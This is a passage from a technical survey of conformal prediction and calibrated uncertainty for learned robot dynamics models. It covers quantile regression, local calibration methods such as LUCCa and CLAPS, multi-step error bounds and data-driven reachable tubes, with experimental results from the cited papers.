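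CQR's intervals can also miss more often at one end than at the other. A robot with a wall on one side may need a separate guarantee for that side, which Romano and colleagues provide by calibrating each end at its own level. In their tests, this increased the average width of the network's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58, in multiples of the average size of the outcome. For a one-sided limit such as x ≤ 2.0, only the upper end matters, so the engineer can train a single output, upper, at level 1 − α and calibrate it with the score y − upper.

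The 2019 tests covered eleven standard regression data sets, each split at random 20 times, with a 90% coverage target. They used neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

| Method | Network: width | Network: coverage | Forest: width | Forest: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, absolute residual | 2.16 | 89.92% | 2.24 | 89.99% |
| Split conformal, residual divided by its predicted size | 1.81 | 89.95% | 1.82 | 89.95% |
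| Raw quantiles | 1.49 | 88.51% | 2.23 | 92.62% |
| CQR | 1.40 | 90.05% | 1.41 | 90.33% |

CQR produced the narrowest intervals with either model, even though the raw quantile models also trained on the calibration data. Romano and colleagues attribute this partly to negative corrections and partly to tuning. The two outputs need not be set to the 5% and 95% levels, because the correction restores coverage, and cross-validation on the training data tended to choose levels that gave narrower raw intervals.

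These experiments used data on topics such as medical spending, bicycle hire and the strength of concrete, not control. Random splitting made the calibration and test data exchangeable, but data logged from a robot are not guaranteed to be.

### Quantile regions for several state variables

When the state has several variables, the simplest method is to give each one its own pair of quantiles and score each transition by its worst variable, which produces a box-shaped region. A more naturally shaped region requires defining a multivariate quantile, which is hard because vectors have no obvious order from low to high.

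Optimal transport ranks error vectors by pairing them with reference points spread over a ball so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. The farther an error's partner lies from the centre, the more extreme the error counts as being. *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this ranking to build regions without choosing their shape in advance. *Neural Optimal Transport Meets Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2025) trains a network to do the mapping, so the region can also change with the input.

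Like ordinary quantiles, these multivariate quantiles typically have guaranteed coverage only in the limit of unlimited data, as Ndiaye (2025) notes in *Beyond Uncertainty Sets*. Ndiaye adds a conformal step to restore the guarantee for finite samples. The computation grows with the cube of the number of points, so 1,000 points require on the order of a billion operations.

### Recalibrating a whole distribution

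Some planners need the full distribution of the next state, not just an interval, for instance to compute the average reward of a plan. Recalibration adjusts a predicted distribution until its stated quantiles match observed frequencies.

Let F be the predicted cumulative distribution for one transition, and y the observed next state. F(y) is the quantile level at which the outcome fell. If the model is right, 95% of the outcomes in a calibration set have levels of 0.95 or less, and the same holds for every other level. Suppose that only 88% of outcomes fall below the stated 95% quantile, while 95% fall below the stated 99% quantile. The engineer can correct this by using the stated 99% quantile as the 95% quantile. In general, the engineer fits an increasing function r from stated levels to observed fractions and replaces F with r(F).

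In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) added this step to agents that learn a dynamics model from their own experience and plan with it. After each round of data collection, the agent refits the model on one part of the data, refits r on the other and plans with the adjusted model. One test used an existing ensemble of mean-variance networks as the model on the standard simulated running task HalfCheetah. The recalibrated agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, 50% fewer than the leading method of the time needed.

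A second test, on stock control, shows more clearly how calibration changed decisions. The agent ordered perishable goods for a supermarket chain, and each unit wasted or out of stock counted equally as a loss. With the original model, 1.0% of units were wasted and 5.4% were out of stock. Recalibration raised waste to 2.2% but cut stockouts to 2.8%, and total losses fell from 20,506 units to 16,793.

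The guarantee is weaker than the conformal one because Malik and colleagues claim calibration only "in the limit of enough data". With 50 calibration transitions, the fitted function r may be quite inaccurate, and the method does not correct for this, whereas the conformal rank p accounts exactly for the size of the calibration set. They also prove that, in a system with finitely many states, a calibrated model gives the correct average value of a policy. But a model that ignores the input and always predicts the long-run distribution of states is also calibrated, and a planner could not use it to distinguish good inputs from bad ones. Malik and colleagues therefore require predictions to be sharp as well as calibrated.

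### Quantile networks in controllers

Some controllers use quantiles without correcting them. Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict ten steps at once and required the 5% and 95% quantiles at every step to stay within the limits. They tested the controller on a simulated linear system with two states and measured violations at the time step where they were most frequent across 1,000 runs. Planning on the median alone violated a limit in 56.3% of runs at that step. A classical robust controller, which keeps a worst-case margin around its plan, violated one in 6.2% of runs. The quantile controller used a smaller margin and violated one in 5.8%, about what a 5% miss rate would produce. But the network had learned this very simple system from a simulated record of 422,000 inputs, so the result provides little evidence about uncorrected quantiles fitted to scarce data.

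A more demanding case from chemical engineering is the slug flow crystallizer. Liquid moves through a long tube in slugs separated by air, and crystals grow inside each slug while an outer tube controls the temperature. Johnson, de Vries and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models*, simulated this process in detail. The simulation was too complex to optimise directly, so they trained small networks on 50,000 samples from it. The controller had to maximise throughput and typical crystal size while keeping d₉₀, a diameter near the top of the size range, below a limit.

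They compared CQR with a Bayesian last layer, a network that puts a Gaussian distribution on the weights of its final layer only and so predicts a Gaussian outcome. The controller planned for three futures at once, starting from the top, middle and bottom of the interval for the next step, and penalised violations of the limit in all three. The baseline was a plain network with no uncertainty estimate. Partway through each run, the share of crystals in the incoming liquid fell to a tenth, which made d₉₀ much more variable.

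| Model | Coverage on test data | Time steps over the limit | Average relative violation | Average cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | – | 31% | 3.7% | −5.28 |
| CQR, 95% target | 95.08% | 8% | 1.0% | −4.25 |
| Bayesian last layer, ± 2σ | 96.01% | 32% | 2.4% | −4.88 |

The Bayesian and CQR models had almost the same coverage on test data, yet the controller using the Bayesian model broke the limit four times as often. With so much training data, little uncertainty remained in the Bayesian model's weights, so the width of its interval came almost entirely from a constant noise term and did not change when the process became more variable. The CQR interval widened, and most of the CQR controller's violations occurred around the moment of the change. This extra caution came with the worst control cost of the three.

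With little data, the advantage can reverse. Johnson and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 24 sizes and found that CQR improved markedly as the sets grew. They recommend the Bayesian model when data are scarce, because a Bayesian last layer widens its interval when the network has to extrapolate and CQR has no way to do this. All these results come from simulation.

*End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to predict indoor conditions in buildings and calibrates the network's errors without quantile outputs. The safety margin depends on how many steps ahead the prediction looks but is otherwise fixed, like the ± 0.10 in the running example.

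Lu and colleagues tested their controller on a physical gimbal. It adds the predicted median error to its model and holds part of the motor command in reserve, with the amount set by the width of the interval. Over seven runs per design, the pointing error averaged 7.49 milliradians with neither feature, 4.59 with the median alone and 3.94 with both, so the median correction accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. The reserve also stopped commands from occasionally reaching the motor's limit. No run compared the varying reserve with a fixed one while keeping the median correction, so the benefit of varying the reserve remains unknown.

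In one run, the intervals covered 98.5% and 97.9% of the one-step errors on the two axes, against a target of 90%. The design favours wide intervals because the correction can never be negative and because the controller takes the larger of the two distances from the median to the quantiles and applies it on both sides, which discards any asymmetry. Lu and colleagues state that they have no coverage guarantee. Their 6,503 calibration examples are overlapping stretches of four recordings, which they also used to help choose the network. Even with four recordings kept only for calibration and one score from each, a finite conformal interval could guarantee at most 80% coverage.

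## Can the interval be right at each state and input, and not only on average?

Suppose a car's calibration data come 90% from dry road and 10% from ice. If its intervals contain 99% of outcomes on dry road and 9% on ice, overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%, which meets a 90% target. But if the intervals have the same width C for every state and input, a short icy route appears as safe as a long dry one. A planner then chooses the icy route because it is shorter, even though 91% of outcomes on ice fall outside the interval.

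The planner needs conditional coverage, which is a separate promise for every state x and input u:

P(next state lies in the interval, given x(k) = x and u(k) = u) ≥ 1 − α.

### Why no method can promise this for all data

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage, meaning the required coverage at each state and input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the result. If a method has conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every state and input, except those with a positive probability of occurring exactly.

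Position, speed and torque vary continuously, so the calibration set practically never contains the robot's exact current state and input, and any interval there relies on nearby data. Suppose the warehouse floor has a coin-sized spot of oil that no calibration run crossed. The data would be the same without the oil, so the method returns the same interval at that spot either way. But on the oil the robot might slide 10 cm or 10 m, and a guarantee that holds for every distribution has to allow for both. Since the oil could be anywhere, the interval has to be unboundedly wide everywhere. The procedure that returns the whole warehouse nine times in ten and the empty set otherwise does have exact conditional coverage, but it is still useless.

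The argument fails if states recur exactly, for instance when the model's only inputs are one of two floor types and one of three speed settings. It also fails if engineers assume that the error distribution changes gradually from one state to the next, which rules out the oil spot. Coverage at each point can then approach the target as the data grow and the method uses ever smaller neighbourhoods. Vovk recommends aiming for approximate and asymptotic coverage of this kind, but such coverage gives no definite guarantee for a log of fixed size.

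### What can still be guaranteed

One way to relax the requirement is to ignore rare conditions. Barber and colleagues considered methods that cover at least 1 − α of outcomes in every group of states and inputs that has probability δ or more. A crude way to achieve this is to reduce the overall miss rate to αδ. Even if every miss falls in a single group of probability δ, the miss rate in that group is αδ/δ = α. With this method, the car would need 99% coverage overall to get 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the driving.

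Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this. For groups as small as 1% of the driving, the car would need 99.9% coverage overall. That would require at least 999 calibration errors, and the intervals would have to be wide enough everywhere to include very rare errors.

The requirement makes the intervals this wide because it covers every possible group, including scattered states with nothing in common. Engineers usually care about simpler groups, such as all states close to the current one. For these, Barber and colleagues compute a conformal threshold for every allowed group that contains the current state and enough data, and use the largest. The intervals stay reasonably narrow if the family of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. Finding the largest threshold may take too much computation, though, and they leave an efficient version for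 nearby-state groups as an open problem.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists further options. One requires the difference between actual and target coverage to average zero when weighted by a chosen function h of the state and input. If h is 1 on ice and 0 elsewhere, coverage on ice must equal the target. Extra assumptions also help. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method that achieves approximate conditional coverage by assuming that the scores follow a mixture distribution.

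The simplest option, which the robotics work below uses, is to divide the states and inputs into a fixed list of regions and run split conformal prediction separately in each. Coverage is then at least 1 − α in every region, but only on average within it.

### Dividing the error by its predicted size

Before dividing anything into regions, it's worth making the score itself adapt. Like CQR, a scaled score produces intervals whose width varies, but it needs only an estimate σ̂(x, u) of how large the error tends to be. The score is

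R = |x(k+1) − x̂(k+1)| / σ̂(x(k), u(k)),

and the interval is the prediction ± C·σ̂.

For the robot that drives on carpet and tile, the fixed 90% interval of ± 3.85 cm covers nearly all errors on carpet and 80% of errors on tile. If σ̂ matches the true standard deviations, 1 cm on carpet and 3 cm on tile, the scaled errors have the same distribution on both floors, C is 1.64, and coverage is 90% on each. If σ̂ is too small on tile, at 2 cm, C rises to 2.09, and coverage is 96% on carpet and 84% on tile. Average coverage is still 90%, as the conformal guarantee requires, but the guarantee does not ensure equal coverage on the two floors.

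Only the relative sizes of the σ̂ values matter, because multiplying every σ̂ by ten divides C by ten and leaves the intervals unchanged. The ensemble disagreement in RWM-U was far too small but ranked errors well, so a similar ensemble is a reasonable source for σ̂.

With several state variables, a model that predicts a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for each state and input can serve the same purpose. The score is again the Mahalanobis distance √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e), but the ellipsoid's size, shape and tilt now change with the state and input. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, Marques and Berenson (2024) use the resulting threshold to correct the covariance matrix.

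If the Gaussian model were right, the squared distance would follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are state variables. Write χ² for its 1 − α quantile, which is 7.78 for four variables and α = 0.1. Let q̂ be the conformal threshold, the p-th smallest distance in the calibration set. The correction factor is

ξ = q̂²/χ²,

and the planner uses ξΣ in place of Σ. The usual 90% ellipsoid of the new Gaussian contains all y with (y − μ)ᵀ(ξΣ)⁻¹(y − μ) ≤ χ². Multiplying both sides by ξ gives (y − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − μ) ≤ q̂², which is exactly the conformal region. If q̂ is 5.58, then ξ is 4 and every axis of the ellipsoid doubles in length.

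Many planners already accept Gaussian predictions, so they need no other change. The guarantee holds even if the true errors aren't Gaussian, but it applies only to the ellipsoid at the level used for calibration. If a Gaussian is calibrated at 90%, its 99% ellipsoid may still cover fewer than 99% of outcomes.

### LUCCa: a separate factor for each region

A single ξ enlarges Σ equally on dry road and on ice, which doesn't help if the model's own Σ ignores the ice. The method of Marques and Berenson, Local Uncertainty Conformal Calibration (LUCCa), therefore computes many factors:

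1. Collect transitions in the place where the robot will work, and compute the Mahalanobis distance for each.
2. Split them at random into two parts.
3. On the first part, fit a decision tree that predicts the distance from the state and input. The tree divides the space with a series of cuts, such as "forward speed above 0.4", choosing each cut so that distances within the resulting pieces vary as little as possible. The final pieces are called leaves.
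4. On the second part, run split conformal prediction within each leaf to get its own factor ξₖ.
5. While planning, find the leaf for each state and input and multiply Σ by that leaf's factor.

Step 2 needs the split because the cuts are fitted to the first part of the data, including its noise. Only distances computed from data not used to choose the cuts are therefore exchangeable with future distances in the same leaf.

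Marques and Berenson tested LUCCa in simulation on a double integrator, a point moving in the plane and controlled through its acceleration. In slippery parts of each environment, the true system's drift and response to inputs were both 1.3 times as large as in the model. The planner looked eight steps ahead and penalised both uncertainty and plans whose 90% ellipsoids touched an obstacle. Over 30 runs in each of four environments, collision rates were 0 to 3% with LUCCa (one collision in 120 runs) and 30% to 83% with the model's uncalibrated covariance. Runs with LUCCa sometimes took longer. In the narrow-passage environment, they averaged 505 steps, compared with 367 without it.

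That experiment doesn't separate the benefit of local factors from the benefit of calibration itself. A later experiment by Marques and Berenson does, by including a single conformal factor for each map. It also tests a newer method, OCULAR, and uses a similar robot on four maps, with a 90% target and 30 planning runs per map. Ranges in the table are across maps, and volumes are relative to the smallest ellipsoid of the same shape that would have covered 90%.

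| Method | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Volume, normal ground | Volume, slippery ground | Runs without collision that reached every goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0–33% |
| One factor | 100% | 62–72% | 40–53 | 0.7–0.9 | 0% |
| LUCCa | 91% | 93–94% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 100% |
| OCULAR | 91% | 91–94% | 1.0–1.1 | 1.1–1.2 | 100% |

The single factor did worse than no calibration. Its regions on normal ground were so large that every plan the planner considered touched an obstacle. The planner penalized collisions rather than forbidding them, and since every plan now incurred the penalty, the robot headed for the goal and hit obstacles on the way.

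LUCCa's guarantee requires calibration transitions from the deployment setting. Because the tree uses the robot's position on the map, every new map needs new data. For example, the robot has to drive over an icy corner to collect data about it. For a general model, the guarantee also applies only to the first step of a plan, because later steps start from a predicted distribution instead of a measured state and so are not exchangeable with the calibration data. Marques and Berenson extend the guarantee to later steps for linear models under additional assumptions about the controller.

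OCULAR relaxes the first condition by replacing position with a camera view of the ground ahead. A neural network compresses the view to a few numbers, which the tree uses together with velocity and input. In the test above, OCULAR matched LUCCa even though all of its calibration data came from the other three maps. The simulation suits this approach because slippery ground is equally slippery on every map and the camera identifies it without error, whereas real ice varies in how slippery it is and can look like wet asphalt.

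Marques and Berenson also report that poor settings for the network or the tree can leave OCULAR with too little coverage. The guarantee is for whole leaves, so a leaf that mixes ice and dry road can repeat the problem from the start of this section on a smaller scale. They tested an extreme case by removing the camera information. Regions on normal ground were then about 60 times too large, yet all planning runs still succeeded, taking 2% to 7% more steps than with OCULAR. On these maps, distinguishing between velocities and inputs was evidently enough for safety, and the camera information mainly saved time.

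### Regions for position and heading

An ellipsoid poorly fits the uncertainty in a wheeled robot's position. If the robot drives forward with a slightly uncertain heading, its possible end positions lie along an arc, in a banana-shaped region. Subtracting headings as ordinary numbers can also overstate the error, because 359° and 1° differ by 2°, not 358°.

Marques, Ghaffari and Berenson (2025), in *Lies We Can Trust*, address both problems with a method called CLAPS. It treats a position and heading together as an element g of a Lie group, here the group of all shifts and rotations of the plane. If g̃ is the predicted element and g the actual one, then g̃⁻¹g is the movement that would carry the robot from where the model put it to where it really is. The logarithm of this movement is a vector of three numbers, the steady forward, sideways and turning motion that would produce it. The score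 is the Mahalanobis distance of that vector,

R = √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e), with e = log(g̃⁻¹g).

Calibration then proceeds as before, with a factor q̂²/χ² for three dimensions. The resulting region is an ellipsoid in e and becomes banana-shaped when mapped back to positions and headings. CLAPS uses one factor for all states and inputs, so its guarantee is marginal. The regions vary from state to state only as much as the model's Σ does.

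Marques and colleagues tested CLAPS on a simulated JetBot and a real MBot, both small two-wheeled robots, predicting half a second ahead with a 90% coverage target. The simulation used 40,500 calibration transitions and 625 test cases, each with 100,000 simulated outcomes. The real robot experiment used 237 calibration transitions (about two minutes of driving) and 4,511 test transitions.

| Method | JetBot coverage | JetBot volume | MBot coverage | MBot volume |
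|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, uncalibrated | 82.7% | 0.47 | 70.6% | 0.27 |
| Covariance fitted to the errors | 89.2% | 3.06 | 87.4% | 0.08 |
| Conformal ball | 89.9% | 2,137 | 90.5% | 2.09 |
| Conformal ellipsoid | 91.2% | 2.86 | 91.8% | 1.30 |
| CLAPS | 90.0% | 1.00 | 90.4% | 1.00 |

CLAPS had the smallest regions of the conformal methods on both robots. Its advantage over the ellipsoid was smaller on the real robot, where heading was less uncertain and the banana was therefore less curved.

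In the second row, a single covariance matrix fitted to the calibration errors on the MBot covered 87.4%, slightly below the 90% target, with regions a twelfth the volume of CLAPS's. A conformal correction of that matrix would probably have reached 90% with regions still far smaller than CLAPS's, but Marques and colleagues did not include that combination. The shape of the score can help shrink the regions, but a poor Σ from the model can enlarge them by much more. The researchers also shuffled the MBot data before dividing it into calibration and test sets, so the 90.4% coverage is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a different day or floor.

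### Errors that depend on what a camera sees

Local calibration also applies when the dynamics are known but the controller has to estimate the state from images. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of this estimate separately in each region of the state space.

To make the bounds hold at every step of a run, the method scores each run and region by the largest error while the system was in that region. Region i gets its own miscoverage level αᵢ, and these levels add up to α. The chance that any bound fails during a run is at most the sum of the chances for the separate regions, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α. LUCCa can use the full α in every leaf because its guarantee covers one transition at a time.

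A genetic algorithm divides the state space into regions by repeatedly combining and randomly altering the best candidate divisions. It prioritises tight bounds in regions that the system visits often and early in a run, because early errors have the most time to grow.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them, with a 95% target. They then used the bounds to calculate a reachable tube over 90 steps. Its total width was 4.36 with seven regions, compared with 5.51 for the best of several bounds that varied with time instead of state. With only two regions, the width was at least 9.5, much worse than with the time-based bounds. But the calculation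 with seven regions took 256 hours, compared with 48 hours for the time-based bound, because a tube that crosses a boundary between regions splits into branches that the software has to follow separately.

### Each region needs its own data

Each region now needs at least (1−α)/α calibration errors of its own, which is 9 for 90% coverage. Geng and colleagues' stricter guarantee requires more data. Dividing α = 0.05 equally among seven regions requires at least 139 runs through each.

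The number of regions can grow exponentially with dimension. The double integrator has four state variables and two inputs. Dividing the range of each into three bands gives 3⁶ = 729 regions, which need at least 6,561 calibration transitions for 90% coverage. A quadrotor with twelve state variables and four inputs has 65,536 regions even if each range is only cut in half, and these need about 590,000 transitions. A decision tree reduces the problem by splitting only where the errors differ, so it can avoid splitting on irrelevant variables, but identifying those variables also takes data. On the four maps above, LUCCa had between 71,000 and 147,000 transitions per map and used 70% of them to fit the tree.

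Meeting the minimum doesn't make every region reliable. If 100 regions each have 99 errors and a 90% target, about six will have actual coverage below 85%, and the calibration data can't show which ones. To be 95% confident that all 100 regions have at least 90% coverage, an engineer can allow each region a 0.05% chance of falling short. Under the exact binomial rule, each region then needs at least 73 independent errors.

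Ordinary driving also yields the least data where the errors are largest, because drivers avoid those conditions. If a log of 1,000 transitions includes only five on black ice, the 90% interval there is infinite. The planner then has to stay off the ice until somebody records at least four more transitions there.

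## How is the error bounded several steps ahead?

A predictive controller plans several steps ahead, but a one-step interval covers only one transition from a measured state. After that, the model starts from its own previous prediction, which is already wrong. In the running example, the model predicts a drift of 1.80 from x = 1.5 with no input. If the real drift is 1.90 and the next planned input is −0.3, the model then predicts 1.2 × 1.80 − 0.3 = 1.86, while the same formula applied to the real state gives 1.98. The error grows from 0.10 to 0.12 before the second step adds its own error.

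The planner also needs every interval in a plan to hold, since going past the limit once is enough to cause a collision. Five intervals with 90% coverage each don't guarantee this. If their misses were independent, at least one interval would miss in 41% of plans.

### Calibrating each step separately

Engineers can measure the errors at longer horizons directly. They start the model from the initial state of a recorded run, feed it the recorded inputs and note how far its prediction is off after one step, two steps and so on. They then compute a separate conformal interval for each horizon.

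They combine the intervals with the union bound: the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the separate probabilities that each one misses. For 90% joint coverage over five steps, each interval can have a miscoverage level of 0.02, because 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. That level requires at least 0.98/0.02 = 49 calibration errors at each step. The same 49 independent runs can supply the errors for all five steps, because the union bound holds however strongly the steps depend on one another.

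Longer plans require more runs. In a 50-step plan, each step has a level of 0.002, which requires 499 runs, and each interval must reach far into the tail of its error distribution. Much of that width may be unnecessary. A robot that is off course at step three is usually still off course at step four, so misses tend to occur in the same runs. If every miss in the five-step plan occurs in the same 2% of runs, joint coverage is 98% and the intervals are wider than the target requires.

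### Scoring whole runs

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the union bound by giving each run a single score. If eₜ is the size of the error t steps ahead, the score over T steps is

R = max(w₁e₁, …, w_T e_T),

where the weights w make errors at different horizons comparable. As with the scaled maximum over several state variables, a conformal threshold C on these scores bounds all the errors at once: with probability at least 1 − α, every eₜ stays within C/wₜ.

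Nine independent runs suffice for 90% coverage, whatever the horizon, but each run counts as only one data point.

Suppose typical errors in the running example are 0.06, 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.22 at steps one to five, and each weight is one divided by the typical error. A run with errors of 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.30 has its largest weighted error at the last step, so its score is 0.30/0.22 = 1.36. If the threshold is 2, the intervals extend 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 and 0.44 on either side of the predictions. With equal weights, the large errors at step five would largely determine the threshold, and the interval at step one would be as wide as the one at step five.

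Cleaveland and colleagues use some of the runs to search for weights that add up to one and minimise the 1 − α quantile of the scores. They then calibrate on the remaining runs.

The method was tested on two forecasters with a 95% target, and each test was repeated 100 times. One network predicted the paths of simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, and the other predicted the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter over 25 steps. Both forecasts spanned 2.5 seconds. The method's regions contained the whole trajectory in 95.6% of pedestrian runs and 95.3% of F-16 runs, compared with 99.5% and 99.3% for the union bound. They were also smaller than the union bound's regions, with the larger reduction for pedestrians.

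Cleaveland and colleagues attribute the difference to the tails of the error distributions. For 20 steps, the union bound requires the 99.75% quantile of the error at each step, while the run score requires only its own 95% quantile. Those quantiles are far apart when large errors are rare but severe, and close together when the tail is short. Choosing weights also uses up data. On the F-16, assigning 400 of the 1,000 runs to the weights instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller, but coverage varied more between repetitions because fewer runs were left for calibration.

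### Propagating a one-step bound

Engineers can calculate how far a one-step error could grow instead of measuring long-horizon errors. This requires the model's Lipschitz constant L. Under the same input, the model's predictions from two states are never more than L times as far apart as the states. The model in the running example multiplies the state by 1.2, so L = 1.2.

Let c be a bound on the one-step residual and E(h) a bound on the error h steps ahead. The real next state is the model's prediction from the real current state plus a residual of at most c. The planner has the model's prediction from a state that is off by at most E(h), and the two predictions differ by at most L·E(h). Therefore

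E(h+1) = L·E(h) + c, with E(0) = 0.

Suppose the engineer has collected enough transitions for a one-step bound of 0.15 at the 98% level. The five bounds are

- 0.15
- 1.2 × 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.33
- 1.2 × 0.33 + 0.15 = 0.546
- 1.2 × 0.546 + 0.15 = 0.805
- 1.2 × 0.805 + 0.15 = 1.116.

The calculation assumes that the one-step bound holds at all five states the robot actually visits, with the inputs it applies there. If each of those transitions has a 98% chance of staying within 0.15, the union bound again gives 90% for the plan. Calibration guarantees the 98% only for transitions exchangeable with the recorded ones. Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, point out that dynamical systems typically violate this condition, because successive states depend on each other and their distribution changes over time. Calibrating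 on a system that has settled into a steady regime removes part of the problem.

If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. After ten steps it is 3.89, nearly twice the limit of 2.0. If L is below 1, the bound levels off at c/(1 − L), which is 0.75 for L = 0.8 and c = 0.15. Feedback that corrects deviations during the plan can bring L below 1 even when the uncontrolled system is unstable.

### Which bound is tightest?

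Propagation assumes that every residual is as large as allowed and pushes in the same direction. If the residuals in the running example are instead independent and Gaussian, with 98% of them within 0.15, those of opposite sign partly cancel. Calibrating separately at each horizon, with plenty of runs, then gives much smaller error bounds than propagation does.

| Steps ahead | Propagated bound | Separate calibration at 98% per step |
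|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.234 |
| 3 | 0.546 | 0.319 |
| 4 | 0.805 | 0.411 |
| 5 | 1.116 | 0.515 |

To stay within the limit of 2.0 at step five, the planner has to keep its prediction below 0.88 with the propagated bound and below 1.48 with separate calibration. Scoring whole runs, with weights matched to the typical errors, would narrow the intervals further, by a little over a tenth. The improvement is modest because Gaussian tails are short and there are only five steps.

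The worst case can also occur. If a sloping floor adds 0.15 to the drift at every step and the model omits this effect, the errors are 0.15, 0.33, 0.546, 0.805 and 1.116. The propagated bound is then tight, although the engineer would do better to correct the model.

With enough independent runs, whole-run scoring usually works best, especially for long horizons and heavy-tailed errors. Separate calibration does about as well when the tails are short or misses at different steps rarely coincide, and it needs no data to choose weights. Propagation is mainly useful when the log contains many transitions but few independent runs, or when the planner uses horizons and input sequences unlike those in any recorded run.

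### From a single run to a reachable tube

A reachable tube is a sequence of sets, one per future step, each meant to contain the state at that step. When the initial state is known, the intervals around the predicted path already form a tube. But before deployment, engineers usually want a tube that holds for every initial state in a region, such as every position from which a quadcopter might begin to hover.

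In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023) build such a tube from a surrogate model fitted to recorded runs. They calculate the set of paths the surrogate can predict from the whole region of initial states, then enlarge this set by a conformal bound on the surrogate's error. The resulting tube contains any real run that starts in the region and stays within the error bound of its predicted path, because the predicted path is in the original set.

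The 2023 method calibrates the error of each state variable at each step separately, then combines the results with a union bound. A quadcopter with 12 state variables over 100 steps has 1,200 such errors. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) report in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* that 99.99% joint coverage would then require at least 24 million calibration points. They instead calibrate one weighted maximum of the errors in each run, which cuts the requirement to about 10,000 runs.

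Their surrogate is a neural network that maps an initial state directly to the entire path, so it never takes its own predictions as input. They train it to minimise a high quantile of the run score instead of the mean squared error, because minimising the mean squared error can leave a few very large errors that would widen the tube. They also penalise the network's Lipschitz constant, since a large one can magnify approximation errors until the tube is useless. Software for verifying neural networks then calculates the surrogate's tube, either exactly or with a faster method that overestimates it.

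The fifth column of the table below gives the share of simulated test runs that stayed inside the tube, and the last column gives the share whose score was below the conformal threshold.

| System | State variables | Steps | Target | Inside the tube | Score below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic motion | 2 | 50 | 95% | 96.31% | 95.05% |
| Hovering quadcopter | 12 | 100 | 99.99% | 100% | 99.99% |
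| Unstable oscillator | 2 | 50 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

More runs stay in the tube than the threshold alone implies, because the tube is built for all initial states and can still contain a run whose surrogate error exceeds the threshold. The guarantee requires so many runs that it is practical only with a simulator. For the quadcopter, Hashemi and colleagues used 40,000 runs for training and another 20,000 for calibration, and training took about two hours.

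A single network for the whole path becomes unwieldy over thousands of steps. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) instead train a small network for each segment of the path to predict that segment directly from the initial state. In the quadcopter tests, these networks are small enough for the exact tube calculation, so less of the tube's width comes from overestimation.

The 2025 method also rotates the error box, which makes it smaller when errors are correlated. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the training errors vary most, aligns the box with them, and centres it on the average error instead of zero. It then calibrates the box's size on new runs.

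This let Hashemi and colleagues build tubes for a quadcopter over 4,501 steps at the 99.99% level and for a car powertrain with 27 state variables over 4,000 steps at the 95% level. For the hovering quadcopter from the 2024 tests, the plotted tubes are narrower than before. But the paper reports no tube volumes or measured coverage, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

### What determines the size of the tube?

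*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), measures how much the choice of error matters. Its method, CDDR, fits a linear model by least squares and propagates the regions of possible initial states and inputs as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. In two dimensions, three vectors generally give a hexagon. Linear models suit this representation because multiplying a zonotope by a matrix, or adding two zonotopes, gives another zonotope and takes little computation.

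For each calibration run, Huang and colleagues start the model at the real initial state, apply the recorded inputs and compare the predicted path with the real one. They divide each variable's error at each step by its standard deviation in the training runs, and the run's score is the largest of these scaled errors. The final tube adds a box, sized by the conformal threshold, to the propagated zonotope at each step. They use Vovk's exact rule, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence for the specific calibration set used. A 95% coverage target then requires at least 59 calibration runs, regardless of the horizon.

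Their main test used a simulated linear system with five state variables, Gaussian noise and a horizon of five steps, with 100 runs for training and 100 for calibration. They compared CDDR with two methods that calibrate on where the states end up. One scores the distance from each state to the model's zonotope, and the other fits a box around the average recorded state without using a model. They also tested all three on runs that started at the corners of the initial region, on runs under a feedback controller, and on runs that started at a corner with the input held at one end of its range.

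| Score | Same conditions as calibration | Corner starts | Feedback controller | Extreme runs | Volume at last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (CDDR) | 100.00% | 99.98% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.0036 |
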